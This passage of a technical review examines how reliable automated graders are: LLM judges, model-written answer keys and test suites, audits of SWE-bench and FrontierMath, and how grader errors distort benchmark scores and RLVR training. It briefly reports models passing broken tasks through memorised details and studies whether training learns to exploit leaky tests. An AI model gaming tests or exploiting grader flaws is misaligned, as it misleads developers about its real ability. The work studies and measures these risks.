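A judge that has no reference answer can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) with 11 judges on 21 tasks, including multiple-choice questions, arithmetic problems and predictions of which of two replies people preferred. In the ordinary condition, the judge worked through the question and assessed the candidate answer in a single reply. In the other, it answered the question in a separate call, without seeing the candidate answer, and the researchers then put its answer in the judging prompt as the reference.

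In the ordinary condition, the judges were too lenient. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. They were especially poor at rejecting wrong answers, even to questions they could answer themselves. On those cases, they scored from 0.46 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

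When the judges used their own answers as references, the scores on the same kind of case rose to between 0.78 and 0.97. A candidate's explanation apparently has less influence on a judge that has already produced its own answer.

But results got worse when the judge's own answer was wrong, because the judge could then reject a correct candidate answer that disagreed with its own. On MMLU-Pro, the method helped overall only when the judge could answer more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets. The models they tested, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, are now old, and stronger models will be above the threshold on more tasks.

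Each of these tasks has one correct answer, so they can't reveal another problem that can arise when several answers are correct. A judge that writes its own reference answer has an answer key with only one entry. In the number task, a judge that first answers 30 has no reason to reject 51 if it allows for other correct numbers. If it treats 30 as the only answer, it will wrongly reject the other 28 correct numbers.

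### Incomplete references and retrieved facts

References that people have compiled also leave out correct answers. While developing their method in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared a judge's yes-or-no verdicts with human labels on 624 answers to questions from established datasets. The judge, which worked from the references, wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66. In most of the 66 cases, the references were incomplete.

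A judge can't repair such a gap by being good at comparison. For each entry k in the key, let M(k) be the set of all answers that mean the same as k. A judge that follows the key perfectly has the accepted set

Ŝ = ⋃ M(k), taken over every k in the key

With the earlier key, which contains only "archetype" and "original", the judge can recognise "an archetype" or the misspelled "orignal", which a literal comparison would reject. But it rejects "pilot", because "pilot" doesn't mean the same as either entry. A stronger judge would also reject it if it followed its instructions, because accepting it requires knowledge that isn't in the key.

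Feng and colleagues supplied such a source. Their development answers included 26 that the dataset marked wrong but human annotators judged factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.291 to 0.339 on average, where 1 is fully correct. Judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.645 to 0.780 on average.

Their finished method, FactForm, works as follows:

1. A model reads the question, without the answer to be graded, and writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia.
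2. Another call condenses the passages found into a short note, or reports that they don't settle the question.
3. The judge reads the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with a fixed set of choices.
4. A program turns the choices into a score. An answer that matches a reference gets full marks without any need for the note. Otherwise the note decides, and if the note is silent on an answer that differs from the references, the judge's own knowledge does.

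A serious factual error lowers the score in every case. Keeping the answer out of the search prevents a confident wrong answer from biasing the results towards passages that seem to support it.

The researchers then tested FactForm on new answers, of which human annotators had labelled 384 as correct or incorrect. They measured the average error on correct answers, the average error on wrong ones, and the mean of the two, which they call the balanced error:

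| Grader | Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| Judge with references, yes or no | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers than the ordinary judge but accepted more wrong ones. Overall, its balanced error was 0.035 lower. Without retrieved facts, its balanced error was 0.087, still about 0.025 lower than the ordinary judge's. That part of the improvement came from the form and from letting the judge use its own knowledge.

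The advantage also disappears when the references are good. On answers that the dataset marked correct, the ordinary judge had the lower balanced error, 0.192 compared with 0.244. With a different judging model, GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than the other graders'.

These datasets' references came from people, and answers that matched them were nearly always correct. The researchers estimated that only about 4% of the answers marked correct in the dataset were factually wrong, while about 30% of those marked incorrect were factually correct. A model-written key may contain more wrong entries, which would make it riskier to give full marks for a match.

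### Judges that apply a rubric

A rubric gives the judge more guidance than a question alone, but the judge can still misapply it. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges misapply sound rubrics. They collected 2,458 cases, each with one criterion and a human verdict on whether the output met it. The outputs were research reports, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, averaging about 49,400 tokens. People wrote the criteria, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones.

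Peng and colleagues scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met with its accuracy on criteria that were not. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding records, at 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, the human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as people, although the paper emphasises the errors that remain. Weaker judges did much worse on the long coding records. For example, Qwen3.5-35B scored 89.3% on reports but only 70.8% on coding.

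The researchers read the wrong verdicts and found two common faults. The first was counting a partly met criterion as fully met. For example, if a criterion requires an agent to run the tests after every change, a judge might accept a record in which the agent ran them after only two of three changes. The second was adding demands that the criterion did not contain, such as a particular wording. These are invented requirements too, but the judge adds them while applying the rubric, so a developer won't find them by reading it.

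A judge can also assess something other than what the criterion requires. In one example from the study, the criterion required an assistant to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused, but it explained that a hidden rule forbade it to reveal secrets. The judge passed the response because it kept the key secret, even though it paraphrased a hidden instruction.

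Leading models tend to make different mistakes. The researchers found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding, while the other two were too permissive, but it was more permissive on reports than on coding.

This overlap, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low, is probably still higher than chance. Suppose two judges are each wrong in 10% of cases, and overlap means the cases where both are wrong as a share of those where at least one is. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases and the overlap would be about 5%. With an overlap of 20%, both are wrong in about 3.3% of cases. A second judge from another developer would still catch most of the first one's errors, but fewer than if their errors were independent.

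Asking the same judge repeatedly is less useful. Taking a majority vote of its answers improved the results, but nearly all of the gain came from the first three to five votes. After that, the remaining errors were mostly ones the judge made consistently.

### Judges and tests as data filters

However, *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that filtering by a judge and filtering by tests gave comparable training data for models that write code.

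The two filters may still accept different programs. A filter can reject many good programs if enough remain, so two filters with very different errors could lead to equally good models. The result is a reason to choose the cheaper or more convenient filter for this purpose, but it is weak evidence about which one to trust to judge a single program.

### Cost, repeatability and inspection

If w is the cost of writing a grader, r the cost of running it once and j the cost of having a judge assess one output, then the written grader is cheaper for more than

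n = w / (j − r)

outputs. Feng and colleagues put the cost of an ordinary reference-based judge at about $0.0008 per answer and that of FactForm at $0.0034. If a checker cost $2 to write and almost nothing to run, it would become cheaper than the ordinary judge after 2,500 answers, and cheaper than FactForm after about 590. In training, every task may need its own checker, so what counts is the number of attempts at each task, which may well be smaller than that.

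Checking each criterion in a separate call requires a lot of reading when outputs are long. To check 20 criteria against a coding record of 49,400 tokens, a judge has to read nearly a million tokens for one attempt. Developers can reduce this by putting several criteria into one call, but when Peng and colleagues did this with four or five criteria, every judge they tested became less accurate on coding records, often by more than ten points. The changes were small on research reports.

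A model judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, while a key or a deterministic test always gives the same one. The evaluator of school exercises in the previous section repeated only a quarter of its fail verdicts on fill-in items. Short factual answers are easier to judge consistently. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the ordinary judges' scores differed between two runs by an average of only 0.016 to 0.021, and FactForm's by 0.014.

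A judge can give consistent scores and still be inaccurate, though. Averaging several runs reduces the error that varies between runs, but not the error that is the same in every run.

A written grader is also easier to inspect. Before grading anything, a developer can read an answer key or run a test suite on a program known to be correct. A judge's standard depends on the model's behaviour as well as the prompt, so the developer has to check a sample of verdicts, and check again whenever the provider updates the model. A judge can explain each verdict, which helps with individual disputes, but reading thousands of explanations takes far longer than reading one written grader.

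### Choosing a method

A written grader is better when the developer can express the task's rule in code, or has both a correct solution to test the grader on and many outputs to grade. A model judge is better for prose, for small numbers of outputs, and for questions whose acceptable answers nobody can list. It works best when it can answer the question itself or has a trustworthy source to consult.

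The error rates also suggest combining the two. An answer that matches a good reference is usually correct, and in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 96% of the programs that passed the Qwen2.5-72B suites were correct. Rejections were much less reliable in both cases. A developer can therefore accept whatever the written grader accepts and send only the rejected outputs to a judge, without presenting the key to it as the final authority. This avoids most calls to the judge when most outputs pass.

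However, the second look can only add acceptances, so it may also accept wrong outputs that were rejected at first. FactForm, which follows a similar order, had an error of 0.073 on wrong answers, compared with 0.027 for the judge that relied on the references alone. In training, where a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones marked correct, this increase in error could outweigh the benefit of recovering correct answers.

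## How do grader errors distort benchmark scores?

A benchmark score is the share of a model's outputs that the grader accepts. False rejections lower it and false acceptances raise it, so a model that scores 60% may solve many more or many fewer than 60% of the tasks.

### From true accuracy to the observed score

Let p be a model's true accuracy, r the grader's false rejection rate on that model's outputs, and f its false acceptance rate. Of every 100 outputs, 100p are correct, and the grader accepts a share 1 − r of them. The remaining 100(1 − p) are wrong, and the grader accepts a share f of those. Therefore

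observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a grader rejects 15% of correct answers (r) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (f). A model with a true accuracy of 70% then scores 62.5% (0.595 + 0.03), and a model with a true accuracy of 10% scores 17.5% (0.085 + 0.09). The two kinds of error cancel when true accuracy p equals f/(r + f), which is 40% here. Models above that level score too low, and models below it score too high. False rejections matter more as models improve, because more of their answers are correct, and a perfect model would score 85% with this grader.

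If r and f are the same for every model, the formula can be rearranged as

observed score = f + p(1 − r − f)

The difference between two models' scores is then their true difference multiplied by 1 − r − f. With the rates above, a lead of 5 points shrinks to 3.75. The ranking stays the same as long as r and f add up to less than 1, but a smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. For the HumanEval+ test suites that Qwen2.5-72B wrote for Chen and colleagues, r was 57.8% and f was 3.4%, which would reduce the same lead to 1.9 points.

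A grader can reverse the ranking of two models if its error rates differ between them. Suppose it never accepts an incorrect output, but it rejects 15% of the correct outputs from a model with 70% true accuracy and 5% of those from a model with 65% true accuracy. The first model scores 0.70 × 0.85, or 59.5%, and the second scores 0.65 × 0.95, or 61.75%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

A grader that favours one style of solution can wrongly reject correct answers from some models more often than from others. The better test suites written by Qwen2.5-14B wrongly rejected 1.0% of correct Qwen programs and 6.4% of other correct programs. At these rates, and ignoring false acceptances, a Qwen model with 70% true accuracy would score 69.3%, while a rival with 73% true accuracy would score 68.3%. A developer who has one company's model write the tests may therefore give that company's models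 an advantage.

False acceptances can also favour particular models. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checks the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult exam for language models, points out that models gain marks by reproducing the mistake in a wrong key. If a model-written key for the number task includes 52, models that tend to make the same mistake as the key's writer will gain most.

### Two audits of SWE-bench

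Three large audits published in 2026 show how common such faults are in well-known benchmarks. People wrote the graders in all three:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the grader | Tasks reviewed closely | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Developers of the software projects | 138 of 500, which a model often failed | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Developers of the software projects | 286 of 731, which an automated filter flagged | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 |
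| FrontierMath | Expert mathematicians | Flagged problems, after an AI-assisted review of all 350 | 42% of the 350 |

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a reported problem in a real Python project. The model gets the report and the code but not the tests. The grader runs the tests that the project's developers supplied with their own fix, along with older tests that check whether everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

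OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found that 35.5% of the tasks had overly narrow tests, which required a particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails immediately.

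Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide because they checked for behaviour the description did not request. For example, one task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three bugs, but the description covers only one. In model-written graders, such unrequested behaviours are called invented requirements. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

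The 59.4% figure comes from a sample of 138 tasks that models often failed. Overly strict tests make a task likely to end up in that sample, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks in the sample make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The other 362 tasks may contain more faults, especially overly lenient tests, which make a task easier to pass and so would tend to keep it out of a sample of frequent failures.

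Models have passed some of those 82 tasks. If none could, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included details memorised from the project's release notes. A model trained on the original fix can meet requirements that cause other models' correct fixes to fail, so the false rejection rate depends partly on what each model has memorised.

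OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the descriptions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were counted as broken. OpenAI puts the overall share of broken tasks at about 30%. Neither process covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so the audit could have missed broken tasks among them.

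Many tests were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the description, and some descriptions suggested the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers listed insufficient checking as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

Models can also pass some broken tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, which could not happen if 30% of them rejected every solution. Excluding tasks with lenient tests, the engineers counted about a quarter of the benchmark as broken, so the model must have passed some tasks with other faults in their tests or descriptions. It could have done so by guessing the expected details or remembering them.

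The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a lower estimate from an independent audit of the whole set, with 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that are too narrow. The audit counted only unsolvable tasks, which may explain most of the difference.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, run by the research institute Epoch AI, is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and answers, and other experts reviewed them. A model submits its answer as a short program, and a script checks the result. Epoch AI originally had reviewers recheck a random sample of problems and found errors in about 1 in 20.

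That estimate proved far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The corrected version followed in June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 out of 350, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The rate was similar for Tiers 1–3 (43%) and Tier 4, the hardest set (38%).

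These totals combine wrong answers with badly stated problems and faults in the checking script, so they don't measure faulty graders alone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while their rankings stayed similar. The errors had evidently lowered scores more than they raised them, and had affected most models to a similar extent.

An earlier correction affected models less evenly. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two of the hardest problems. The grader for one was wrong, and only GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 turned out to have solved that problem. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI corrected it and re-ran every model that had scored above 10%. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Rejecting the right answer to a very hard problem doesn't lower the scores of models that couldn't have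 solved it, so such grader errors can hide a strong model's lead.

### Scores and rankings after correction

Correcting grader errors has sometimes changed benchmark rankings. *UTBoost* (2025) added generated tests to SWE-bench and repaired the software that reads the test results. This exposed 169 wrong fixes that had passed on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version. The corrections changed the ranks of 11 of 45 agents on Verified and 18 of 44 on Lite.

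Small errors could change the rankings because many of the agents had similar scores. The 169 fixes on Verified averaged fewer than four per agent, or less than one percentage point each. Amazon's agent had led by 0.8 points before the correction, but it lost seven passes and a rival, devlo, lost three, which left them tied for first place at 53.6%.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) found a much larger fault when it re-graded 4,320 recorded attempts by four AI agents. The overall score fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and individual agents' scores fell by 24.0 to 33.6 points. By the formula above, the original grader must have accepted at least 83% of the failed attempts.

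The original grader put DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's agent marginally ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus's. The correction lowered DeepSeek's score by 9.1 points more than Qwen's, which left Qwen with the highest score, 73.1%, and a lead of 8.8 points over DeepSeek (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6). The size of this lead is uncertain because the attempts cover only 30 tasks.

Correcting overly strict graders can move scores just as far in the other direction. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) found 262 defects in 63 of the 64 test problems of a scientific programming benchmark. Twelve models had scored 45–60% on the individual steps of the problems, and they scored 84–98% on the corrected version, a gain of 29 to 40 points each. Because the gains differed by up to 11 points, they can change the order of models that had similar scores. However, each model had only one run, so some changes in rank may be due to chance.

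Grader errors also distort comparisons over time. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) re-ran GPT-4 on a corrected benchmark of office tasks, and the model's score rose from 49% to 57%. The corrections affected about 14% of the tasks. Anyone who compared a new model's score on the corrected version with GPT-4's old score would mistake those 8 points for progress.

Some flaws in benchmark questions change model rankings only slightly. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without the questions that had writing flaws. Removing those questions moved models by at most two places in the rankings, though this was more than removing the same number of questions at random. Many of these flaws are unclear questions or wrong options that are too easy to rule out, rather than errors in the answer key.

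Published rankings that changed after a correction are harder to find for benchmarks with model-written keys or tests. The closest case so far is LiveCodeBench, which has model-written test inputs. Ma and colleagues found that 40% of passing programs for hard problems were wrong. If that rate held for a model that scored 50% on those problems, the model would have solved about 30% of them. But Ma and colleagues did not recalculate a ranking. The reversal described above is also a calculation rather than a published change, although the rates it uses, from Chen and colleagues, come from model-written tests.

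### Are human-written graders a sound standard?

The audits show that expert review does not make a grader reliable. Three engineers had approved each task in SWE-bench Verified, and mathematicians had reviewed each problem in FrontierMath. Part of the trouble with SWE-bench is that, as OpenAI explains, developers wrote the tests to validate one specific change, not to grade other people's solutions. That explanation doesn't apply to FrontierMath, whose answers were written for grading.

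This matters for the experiments in earlier sections because most of them compare model-written graders with human-made references. Yin and colleagues and Feng and colleagues found that some human-written references are wrong or incomplete, which can make a model's correct grader appear faulty. A human-written grader is a better standard when somebody has tested it on many independent solutions than when experts have only read and approved it.

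It is tempting to set the 30% of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro beside the 58% of correct programs that the Qwen2.5-72B suites rejected, and to conclude that models write tests about half as well as people. But the first figure is a share of tasks and the second a share of correct outputs. Let q be the share of tasks with an overly strict grader, and s the average share of correct outputs that such a grader rejects. If every task has the same number of correct outputs and the other graders reject none of them, then

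r = q × s

If 30% of tasks have overly strict tests and those tests reject half of the correct solutions, r is 15%. If they reject only one in twenty, r is 1.5%. The audits measured neither s nor r. Their totals also include lenient tests and misleading descriptions, which may not cause any false rejections.

Test suites written by Qwen2.5-72B rejected the reference implementation on 61% of HumanEval+ tasks. This is a share of tasks, but it isn't comparable with SWE-bench figures either. SWE-bench only includes tests that the developers' own fix passes, so its faulty tests typically reject other valid fixes, whereas model-written suites often reject even the reference. The tasks also differ greatly, since HumanEval+ asks for short functions and SWE-bench for changes to large projects.

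A fair comparison would have people and models write graders for the same tasks and run both sets on the same pool of outputs. RubricBench did something similar for rubrics, and the human-written ones led to far more correct verdicts. For test suites, the pool would need correct solutions from many sources, since a pool from one source could fail to expose narrow tests like those OpenAI's engineers found.

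## What happens to a model trained against a faulty grader?

A grading error on a benchmark affects only the model's score, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it changes the model itself, because training makes accepted answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. The damage depends largely on whether the errors are random or always affect the same answers.

### Errors that fall at random

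Suppose a grader's false rejection rate r and false acceptance rate f are the same whichever answer the model gives. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer earns 0, the average reward of a model with accuracy p follows the previous section's formula for a benchmark score:

f + (1 − r − f)p

The factor in front of p, 1 − r − f, determines how much the average reward rises as the model becomes more accurate. If r is 0.2 and f is 0.1, each extra point of accuracy raises the average reward by 0.7 points. The model learns more slowly than with a perfect grader, because the signal is weaker, but it can still raise its reward only by becoming more accurate. If r and f add up to 1, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward and the model learns nothing. If they add up to more than 1, training favours wrong answers.

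Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this relation and two ways to correct for the errors. The "backward" correction replaces each reward R with

(R − f) / (1 − r − f)

With the rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The grader accepts 80% of correct answers, so their average reward is 1, while wrong answers average 0. The developer has to know both rates to make this correction, and dividing by 1 − r − f magnifies random variation when 1 − r − f is small.

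The "forward" correction requires only r. It gives accepted answers a weight of r and rejected answers a weight of r − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers and, on average, has no direct effect on correct ones. Correct answers still become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

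Both corrections need care in practice because a common training algorithm can cancel them. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. This step cancels any fixed rescaling, so a group with rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 produces the same update as one with rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections where this step cannot remove them.

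### Rechecking rejected answers

Checkers for mathematics often use fixed rules to compare a model's final answer with a reference, and may reject 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. *TinyV* (Cai et al., 2025) found that more than 38% of the answers such a checker had marked wrong in one training dataset were correct.

That figure is a share of the rejections, so it isn't the false rejection rate. Suppose a checker accepts 60 of 100 answers, all correct, and 15 of the 40 it rejects are also correct. Then 37.5% of its rejections are mistakes, but its false rejection rate is 20%, because it rejected 15 of the 75 correct answers.

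*TinyV* proposes a small model judge that rechecks rejected answers. Cai and colleagues tried the idea on four models. In one condition, every answer that the judge reinstated earned a reward. In another, the rechecks served only to estimate r for the forward correction. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Judge only | Rules, with reinstated answers | Rules, with forward correction |
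|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Three of the four models did worse when the answers reinstated by the judge were also rewarded than with the rules alone, probably because the judge reinstated some wrong answers along with the correct ones. With the judge as the only grader, Llama-3.2-3B ended up less accurate than before training.

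The forward correction gave the best average for every model. It also makes a rejected answer count for more than an accepted one, and some of the gain may come from that change rather than from removing the errors.

In a further test, Cai and colleagues made the grader's errors depend on the answer's format. The false acceptance rate was 0.2 throughout, but the false rejection rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Without a correction, training reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the forward correction, accuracy rose to 31.9%. The simple formula predicts slow improvement even without a correction, because correct answers still received higher average rewards than wrong ones in every format. The decline is therefore a reason to be wary of relying on the formula, though the test covered only one small model.

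### Errors that always fall on the same answers

A faulty answer key, such as the number key that omits 51 and includes 52, produces the same grading errors every time, so more attempts do not average them out.

Suppose a model answers a question with these probabilities:

| Kind of answer | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the key | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correct but missing from the key | 0.2 | 0 |
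| Wrong but in the key | 0.1 | 1 |
| Wrong and not in the key | 0.2 | 0 |

Of the model's answers, 50% are correct and rewarded, 20% are correct but not rewarded, and 10% are wrong but rewarded. The model's true accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and its average reward is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. One sixth of the rewarded answers are wrong. The key misjudges 30% of the answers, but the reward is only 0.1 below the accuracy because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

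The false rejection rate is now 0.2/0.7, or 29%, and the false acceptance rate is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. With these rates, the formula gives the correct reward of 0.6. But it can't be used to predict what happens next, because the rates change as the model's answers change.

If the model replaces the correct answers missing from the key with correct listed ones, its reward rises to 0.8 and its accuracy stays at 0.7. If it replaces them with wrong listed ones, its reward also rises to 0.8, but its accuracy falls to 0.5. The training algorithm can't distinguish these two changes by their rewards. A model that gives only listed answers earns the maximum reward of 1, and if it keeps the original five-to-one mix of correct and wrong ones, its accuracy is 0.83. Training on this key can therefore improve the model's accuracy while the reward overstates it.

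When a task asks for a single answer, leaving some correct answers out of the key doesn't necessarily reduce the model's accuracy. A model that always answers 30 on the number task is always right, even if the key lacks 51. But missing answers make the model's output less varied, and they slow learning when most of the correct answers the model can produce are missing from the key. Wrong entries in the key are more likely to reduce accuracy because they reward mistakes.

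### Training on model-written keys

Chen and colleagues measured the cost with pairs of training runs that were identical except for the key. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to give one answer per question. In each pair, one run used keys that Qwen2.5-14B had written in a single pass, and the other used reference keys. They repeated each pair with six random seeds:

| Task | Untrained | Model-written keys | Reference keys | Loss |
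|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 88.8% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 1.9 points |
| Synonyms, scored by WordNet | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 points |

The number task gives the cleaner estimate, because arithmetic determines every acceptable answer. Researchers trained the model on 100 rules, such as "between 1 and 100 whose two digits differ by exactly 2", and tested it on 60 others. The 14B model's keys for such rules were fairly accurate (see the section on answer keys), but training on them produced about three-quarters of the improvement that exact keys did. Because the test rules were new, the shortfall can't come from memorising particular wrong numbers.

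The exact keys did better in all six pairs, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. If neither kind of key were better, all six differences would point the same way about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)^6). Differences this small are easy to mismeasure. With eight sampled answers per test question, one pair had seemed to favour the model-written keys by 0.8 points. When the researchers took 32 samples per question and repeated the scoring three times, that pair favoured the exact keys instead, and the estimated average loss from using model-written keys fell from 2.3 points to 1.9.

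The model-written synonym keys contained only about half of WordNet's words, but about 88% of the trained model's answers that WordNet counts as correct were still rewarded. The model mostly gave common words, which the keys usually included. Wrong entries in the keys mattered more than missing words. By WordNet's standard, 17.9% of the rewarded answers were wrong after training on these keys, compared with 4.1% after training on WordNet's own lists.

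### Why the synonym loss is uncertain

The experiment does not establish a loss as large as 18.5 points. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so the scoring counts some correct answers as wrong. The comparison also favours the reference keys, because the model trained on WordNet's lists was then scored against those same lists.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of non-WordNet answers that are truly correct after training on model-written keys, and b the same share after training on WordNet. The true accuracies are then

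0.726 + 0.274a and 0.911 + 0.089b

If half of these answers are correct in both cases, the loss shrinks to about 9 points. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.1, it nearly disappears. Chen and colleagues consider a reversal possible only in an extreme case, but a large difference between a and b is plausible because the model-written keys reward synonyms that WordNet lacks. People would have to judge the disputed answers to settle the size of the loss, and nobody did so for the study.

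### Larger models and failed predictions

A stronger model might be expected to learn the task despite a poor key. Chen and colleagues tested this on the synonym task with four more models, using three seeds for each and the same keys throughout. Losses in this table are averages calculated before rounding:

| Model in training | Untrained | Model-written keys | WordNet keys | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
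| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 69.5% | 92.9% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.6% | 61.2% | 93.2% | 32.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.0% | 70.1% | 96.6% | 26.6 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.1% | 63.7% | 91.9% | 28.2 points |

The loss appeared at every model size but did not grow steadily with size. The researchers first saw it rise from 3B to 14B, but withdrew the claim of a trend after adding the 72B model. With only three pairs of runs per model, none of the four additional results can reach conventional statistical significance.

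After training on the model-written keys, the largest model scored 3.9 points lower than it had before training. By WordNet's standard, its answers were already better than training on the keys could make them. Among the other models, the 14B model, which had written the keys, gained least. The keys may have counted its own mistakes as correct, in which case training would reinforce them. Chen and colleagues didn't test that explanation, which would require keys from several writers.

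Two of the study's predictions failed. One was that training on incomplete keys would drive out the correct answers that the keys lacked. Those answers made up 11.2% of the model's correct answers before training and 12.1% afterwards. The share rose to 15.6% after training on WordNet's lists, which reward these answers.

Training reduced the variety of the model's correct answers slightly more with the WordNet keys than with the incomplete, model-written keys. The researchers had also expected the incomplete keys to reduce it more. The average number of different correct answers per question fell from 1.064 to 0.970 with the WordNet keys and to 1.032 with the model-written keys. Each run made only one pass through the training questions, so longer training might still produce the narrowing that the worked example shows is possible.

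### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Persistent errors don't always do measurable harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 programming tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python functions. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and registered the main comparison in advance.

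On 292 new tasks, the version trained on the extra tests did 0.20 percentage points better, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. This met the registered criterion of ruling out a loss of 1.5 points or more. But training improved both versions by only about 2 points, so even a loss of 0.7 points would be around a third of the gain. The number keys of Chen and colleagues reduced the gain from training by a little under a quarter, which is compatible with this result.

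About 15% of the programs that earned a reward under the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang checked all 2,821 recorded cases and concluded that 47.6% of these programs were truly wrong (95% confidence interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. Well under a tenth of the rewards therefore went to programs known to be wrong, which may be one reason the damage was so small.

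The model also showed no sign of learning to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed roughly level during training. On most of the tasks where a particular wrong output kept earning rewards, untrained models already produced the same output. GRPO gives equal credit to correct and wrong programs that pass the weak tests, so when both appear among the attempts at a task, it doesn't favor either. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs in those groups.

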